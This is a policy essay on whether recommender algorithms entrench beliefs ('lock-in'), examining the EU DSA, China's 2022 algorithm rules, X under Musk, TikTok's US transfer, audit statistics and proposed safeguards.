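Good evidence shows that prominence changes what people consume. In the Music Lab experiment, the market was more unequal when songs were listed by popularity. The economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that a place on Today's Top Hits, one of Spotify's largest playlists, gave a song almost 20 million extra streams. But neither result came from a quota, and the evidence that quotas work is much weaker. Even if Europeans started watching more European series, that would not show that the quotas were responsible, because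 streaming companies also make local series to win subscribers. A convincing test would compare similar services before and after only some of them had to change their opening screens.

Even a quota that worked would set requirements for the origin or language of works, not for the ideas in them. It could help keep a small language in use, which matters for collective diversity because songs and arguments are lost when a language disappears. But a service could meet the European quota entirely with crime dramas. It could also fill much of the quota with programmes in English, because British programmes still count as European after Brexit.

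### Could "systemic risk" cover lock-in?

The TikTok and Meta cases show that the Commission is willing to treat a harm as a systemic risk even if the DSA doesn't name it. The Commission would still have to connect lock-in to one of the four groups of risks. Lock-in fits most naturally under civic discourse, along with freedom of information and media pluralism. If a recommender kept objections to a political belief from most people who held it, that could plausibly harm all three. Article 34 also covers "foreseeable" effects, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen.

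Recital 79 of the DSA, part of the introduction that guides how courts read the law, comes close to defining lock-in. It suggests that platforms could judge the severity of a risk by how many people it might affect, whether the damage might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. These criteria don't create a fifth group of risks, but they would give the Commission a reason to take a small effect on public debate more seriously if the effect was likely to last.

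Evidence would be the main obstacle. On addictive design, the Commission could point to research on compulsive behaviour and to records of children using the apps at night. On lasting changes in belief, it would have the experiment on X, which offers only indirect evidence that the effect persists. A company could reasonably reply that the experiment was run on another platform and that the DSA requires an assessment of risks specific to its own service. A demand for a complete redesign would then be hard to defend as proportionate.

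A demand for better evidence would be much easier to defend. The Commission could argue that a platform hasn't properly assessed the risk to civic discourse unless it has checked whether its feed has lasting effects. Companies could start by reporting the results of their long-running tests of chronological feeds. The DSA would need to make companies keep the documents behind each risk assessment for longer than the current three years. Researchers would need those documents to detect a slow change, but by 2030 a platform could lawfully have deleted the ones for its 2026 assessment.

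If such tests found persistent effects, the Commission could begin with measures that let people form their own opinions, such as a reminder to review followed accounts or a reset that actually clears the history. A rule requiring platforms to promote particular views would need a far stronger justification and would risk the state directing its citizens' values.

American regulators would have trouble requiring even the tests. SB 976 originally made companies publish how many minors used their services and how many had a parent's permission for personalised feeds. The district court blocked that requirement on free-speech grounds in 2024, and California did not appeal.

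## How control over ranking can itself cause lock-in

Most proposals for reducing lock-in give someone more influence over what millions of people see, and that influence could also entrench a belief.

Lamerton advises against two kinds of intervention. The first works by suppressing disagreement or criticism, and people can't replace a bad idea or institution if nobody can criticise it. The second gives a central authority control of content, which makes the results depend on that authority's incentives. His example is a technology company that has total control of its recommender and wants profit.

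If applied strictly, the second warning rules out nearly every change to ranking on X or Facebook, because each change goes through a single company. It also applies to the feeds those companies run today. Lamerton wants decentralised interventions carried out with the companies that run large recommenders, but he doesn't explain how interventions carried out with those companies can be decentralised.

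| Lever | Could it suppress criticism? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|
| New optimisation target | Yes, if a penalty treats every change of mind as harm | The platform |
| Diversity objectives | Only by accident, if the system drops an objection because it resembles the claim it answers | The platform |
| Bridging | Yes, for ideas that neither side accepts yet | The platform, and raters where it uses them |
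| User-controlled feeds | Only for people who choose such a feed | Users and feed operators |
| Exposure audits | Not directly, though a regulator may act on the results | Researchers and regulators |
| Legal duties | Yes, if the law favours particular views | The state |

Central control over ranking is most dangerous when it can be used to hide opposition to that control. Suppose a ministry sets ranking rules that demote criticism of the ministry. People who dislike the rules rarely see anyone else object, so they assume they are alone and say less. The recommender then predicts little demand for criticism. The rules can stay in place even if most people privately oppose them.

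### State direction: China's 2022 rules

China has required recommenders to promote officially approved values since 1 March 2022. Article 6 of the rules, which are available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires services to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". Article 11 requires mainstream values to appear in places including front pages, hot search terms, topic lists and pop-up windows. Services that carry news need a permit and may pass on news only from organisations the state has approved.

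Other articles resemble measures that Western campaigners want. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction. Article 12 encourages services to spread out similar content, though partly to reduce "controversies or disputes". Article 17 lets users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that describe their interests. Article 17 took effect more than a year before the DSA's equivalent right applied to the largest platforms.

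The opt-out does little to weaken Article 11, because someone who turns off personalisation can still see the front page and the hot search list, where the approved values must appear. Article 14 also forbids companies to manipulate those lists to influence public opinion, so they may not use the lists for their own purposes in the way Article 11 requires them to for the state.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch and undergo security assessments. The rules set small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for failures such as not registering or not offering the opt-out. For breaches of the duties to promote approved values, they refer to other laws.

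The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, led a campaign in 2022 to enforce the rules. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* lists promoting core socialist values among its aims. But neither document shows how much feeds changed or whether users' beliefs changed.

The rules still come close to the arrangement Lamerton warns about. A user who dislikes one app's ranking can switch to another, but the same duties apply there. The regulator also helps write and interpret the rules and inspect the companies. China controlled its media long before recommenders existed, so the rules extend an old system of control to a new technology.

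### Private ownership: X under Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The company has since changed its ranking weights, and Musk has announced some changes himself. The evidence that he has used the ranking to favour his own posts or politics is much weaker.

Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, compared engagement with Musk's account on X and with other prominent political accounts, including Tucker Carlson's and Kamala Harris's, between January and October 2024. From July, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, likes by 186% and reposts by 238%. The study's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, dates the break to mid-July and says it suggests a change to the platform. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* reports that the study also found a possible advantage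 for some Republican-leaning accounts, and calls the findings preliminary.

The timing fits a change to the algorithm, but it also fits a rise in public interest in Musk. He endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, the day a gunman tried to kill Trump, and many more people may have looked for Musk's posts after that. Comparing him with other political accounts controls for a general rise in interest in politics, but not for new interest in Musk himself. X's internal records could help separate the explanations by showing how often the feed offered his posts to people who hadn't looked for them. Even proof that the algorithm had changed wouldn't show who ordered the change or why.

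The extra conservative content in X's ranked feed in 2023 is not clear evidence of Musk's influence either. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a randomised study, published before Musk bought the company, in which Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries.

The risk of lock-in depends more on whether outsiders could notice a deliberate bias in X's ranking and get it reversed than on Musk's motives. X's published weights make some changes visible, but the company still withholds important models and prompts. However, private control of X has not been very stable. The company has changed hands, its ranking keeps changing, and dissatisfied users can leave for Bluesky or Threads. An owner can bias a feed for an election, but to entrench a belief for generations,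 successive owners would have to keep both the audience and the bias.

### Transfer of control: TikTok in the United States

TikTok's American business changed hands partly because Congress feared that the Chinese government could manipulate its recommendations. A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the business or face a ban. The law also barred any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. In *Executive Order 14352*, Trump (2025) determined that a planned joint venture met these conditions, and the venture began operating in January 2026.

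Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of TikTok's US joint venture. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. Trump's order gives the venture control of the algorithm, the code and content moderation. It also requires every recommendation model that uses American data to be retrained, and "trusted security partners" to monitor these models. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* says the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American data, with Oracle helping to review the code.

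Neither document specifies what the retrained algorithm should optimise for. Retraining updates a recommender's predictions, but it doesn't determine how much weight each prediction gets in the ranking. Any existing American data comes from people who were using ByteDance's ranking, so a new model could learn user habits that the old one had encouraged. According to the think tank FDD (2026), TikTok was already retraining on American data before the deal.

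It is hard to tell how independent the venture is. In a May letter to its chief executive, Senator Markey (2026) complained that ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the venture and that the venture had explained almost nothing about the retraining in four months. He cited a Justice Department official who estimated that the code had two billion lines and said Oracle thought a review would take three years. The official also doubted that reading the code could establish whether a feature had a commercial or malicious purpose.

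In July, the Justice Department (2026) concluded that the venture works independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. But the department was advising the same administration that had approved the deal, which wanted to know whether officials could use TikTok on government devices. Politico reported in October that American staff still work with ByteDance teams on new features and moderation, according to menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026). The report presented no evidence that the Chinese authorities control recommendations. A House of Representatives committee plans to question TikTok on 15 December about possible Chinese influence (Kommersant's *The Information*).

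Within days of the transfer, users complained that TikTok was hiding posts critical of Trump and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* tested this by counting public posts containing particular keywords. Posts about ICE almost vanished on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars, which fits TikTok's explanation that a server outage was responsible. The researchers could not rule out that TikTok had hidden a small number of posts, and they had no data on what TikTok recommended in individual feeds.

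Ibrahim and Girmay looked for a longer-lasting effect in April 2026. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour, from 67 accounts on opposing sides of debates about Trump, ICE, and Israel and Palestine. When they treated every hourly count as a separate observation, one side appeared to get far fewer views per follower. If the counts were independent, the odds against a gap that large arising by chance would be more than 10^140 to one. But they weren't independent, because a video's view count is nearly the same from one hour to the next. When they used one figure per account instead, the gap disappeared. They also assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference existed, and still found a significant gap 95% of the time with the hourly method.

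The result rules out only large effects. On Trump, 31 accounts had relevant videos. When pro-Trump accounts are paired with anti-Trump accounts, the data are compatible with the pro-Trump account getting more views per follower in anywhere from a third to three-quarters of pairs, where half would mean neither side had an advantage. There were too few relevant videos about ICE to draw any conclusion. The study also began after the transfer, so it can't show what the new owners changed.

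IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'* reports that researchers ran 323 experiments with test accounts on TikTok before the 2024 election, when ByteDance still controlled the algorithm. Accounts that started with Republican content received about 11.5% more material from their own side than accounts that started with Democratic content. Repeating these experiments and comparing the results would test the effect of the transfer better than comparing public view counts, although the news and users' interests have also changed.

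Whatever such a test found, the deal has reduced the Chinese government's possible influence and given the US government a possible way to gain some. Trump's order gives the US Attorney General the right to receive information from the venture and its security partners. It doesn't give the Attorney General control of the ranking, but a future administration could pressure the owners.

### One well-meant ranker for everyone

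If every large platform adopted the same ranker to reduce hostility or promote good arguments, its designers would have more influence than Musk or TikTok's owners have. Yet a ranker with these aims would worry people less than a ministry's rules would.

Whoever controls the ranking would first have to decide what to promote. Lamerton calls ideologies anti-rational if they survive by disabling criticism, but a ranking system would have to detect this in individual posts. "Don't trust the official figures" could come from a conspiracy theorist protecting a belief or from a statistician who has found an error. People can also express a correct idea with hostility, as abolitionists often did.

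Designers of a bridging ranker must also choose which divide to bridge, as Community Notes showed. A ranker built around left and right would not help spread ideas that one generation needs to hear from another, or that people in the capital need to hear from people in the countryside.

A single ranker's mistakes would also affect more people. Suppose people publish 1,000 sound but unfamiliar arguments, and any ranker wrongly buries 5% of them. With one ranker, 50 arguments disappear for everyone. With five independent rankers that each serve a fifth of users, the chance that all five bury the same argument is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. The average user still misses 50 arguments, but users of different rankers miss mostly different ones and can tell each other about them.

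This works only if the five rankers are independent. If they all label posts with the same language model, and that model causes 40 of each ranker's 50 mistakes, all five will still hide the same 40 arguments.

Such mistakes could become harder to detect over time. Writers who learn that a certain kind of argument never spreads may stop making it. The ranker then has fewer chances to correct itself, and auditors find fewer buried posts. People who believe their ranker is making the public more rational may also treat complaints as proof that the public needs it, whereas a company that ranks for profit at least has a reason to drop a change that drives users away.

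### Leaving the ranking alone

Supporters of intervention can reply that leaving the ranking alone is also a choice of values. Someone at X chose how much weight its ranking gives to replies. Twitter's tilt before Musk and TikTok's tilt under ByteDance suggest that a feed can favour one political side even when nobody has shown it was intended. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often.

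This is a good reply to the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but some rankings are still more dangerous than others. A feed ranked by engagement will show an idea less if people lose interest in it, whereas a feed that must promote "mainstream value orientations" has to keep promoting them regardless. Goals that name particular beliefs are therefore riskier than goals about how people encounter ideas, such as showing them serious objections to what they share. Someone still has to decide which objections are serious, so even this kind of goal needs safeguards.

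### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Several competing rankers can limit the damage from one bad ranker if people can move between them. Middleware is meant to give people that choice, but splitting a platform by country does not. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the American version of TikTok is "almost a complete fork". The split may have added a ranker, but Americans can't simply choose the old one. If every government supervised its own version, each user could still be limited to one ranker, even with dozens worldwide.

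Expiry dates stop an intervention from continuing merely because nobody ends it, but they are only as effective as the limits on extending them. The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, but Trump ordered five delays in enforcing it, the last of which covered the period until the joint venture was ready. A similar power to postpone expiry could make a one-year ranking rule permanent. Renewal should therefore require a public decision by people who don't run the system. Even then, a rule's effects can outlast it, as when users of a short-video platform kept watching more for weeks after the platform's sleep campaign ended. Expiry could also remove a useful protection and return everyone to engagement ranking.

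Published experiments would let outsiders see what a ranking change did before it became permanent, but companies may not publish them voluntarily. Kommersant's *Зарубежные СМИ* (2026) summarises reports by Bloomberg and Reuters about two experiments at TikTok. In 2022, the company left about 15 million Americans without a protection against harmful content, to test whether safer recommendations reduced the time people spent on the app. In 2023, according to a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, it gave thousands of users a version of its feed-reset tool that did nothing. TikTok acknowledges running tests but denies that they endangered users. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two US senators sent the company 13 questions about the larger experiment in August 2026.

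Companies should also have to publish their plans and data, because a summary can be misleading. Ibrahim and Girmay found either an overwhelming gap or none in the same videos, depending on what they counted as an observation. A company that could choose its method after seeing the results could pick one that gives the answer it wants.

Separating the people who set a ranker's goals from the people who run it makes it harder for either group to protect its own position. In TikTok's joint venture, that separation is incomplete. Oracle owns part of the venture, has an executive on its board, hosts the algorithm and helps review the code, so it has a financial interest in the system it is supposed to check. Yet it can't change the algorithm on its own or block updates from ByteDance's intellectual property, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. A better arrangement would let a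 body that represents users set the goals, make the company responsible for meeting them, and give an auditor with no stake in the business access to the results. Its weak point would be that the company would still know far more about the system than the people setting its goals.

Making ranking changes easy to reverse is the most direct safeguard against lock-in, but it is harder than it sounds. A company can restore old weights quickly, but it can't undo every new follow or recover arguments that people never wrote. To restore an old model, it also needs a saved copy and the right to use it. Users also can't always tell whether a reversal has worked. The people who got TikTok's fake reset believed they had cleared unwanted content from their feeds.

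Before introducing a ranking change for everyone, a platform could run the kind of on-and-off trial proposed earlier for X. If people's feeds and beliefs did not recover after the platform reversed the change, it would need much stronger reasons for going ahead.
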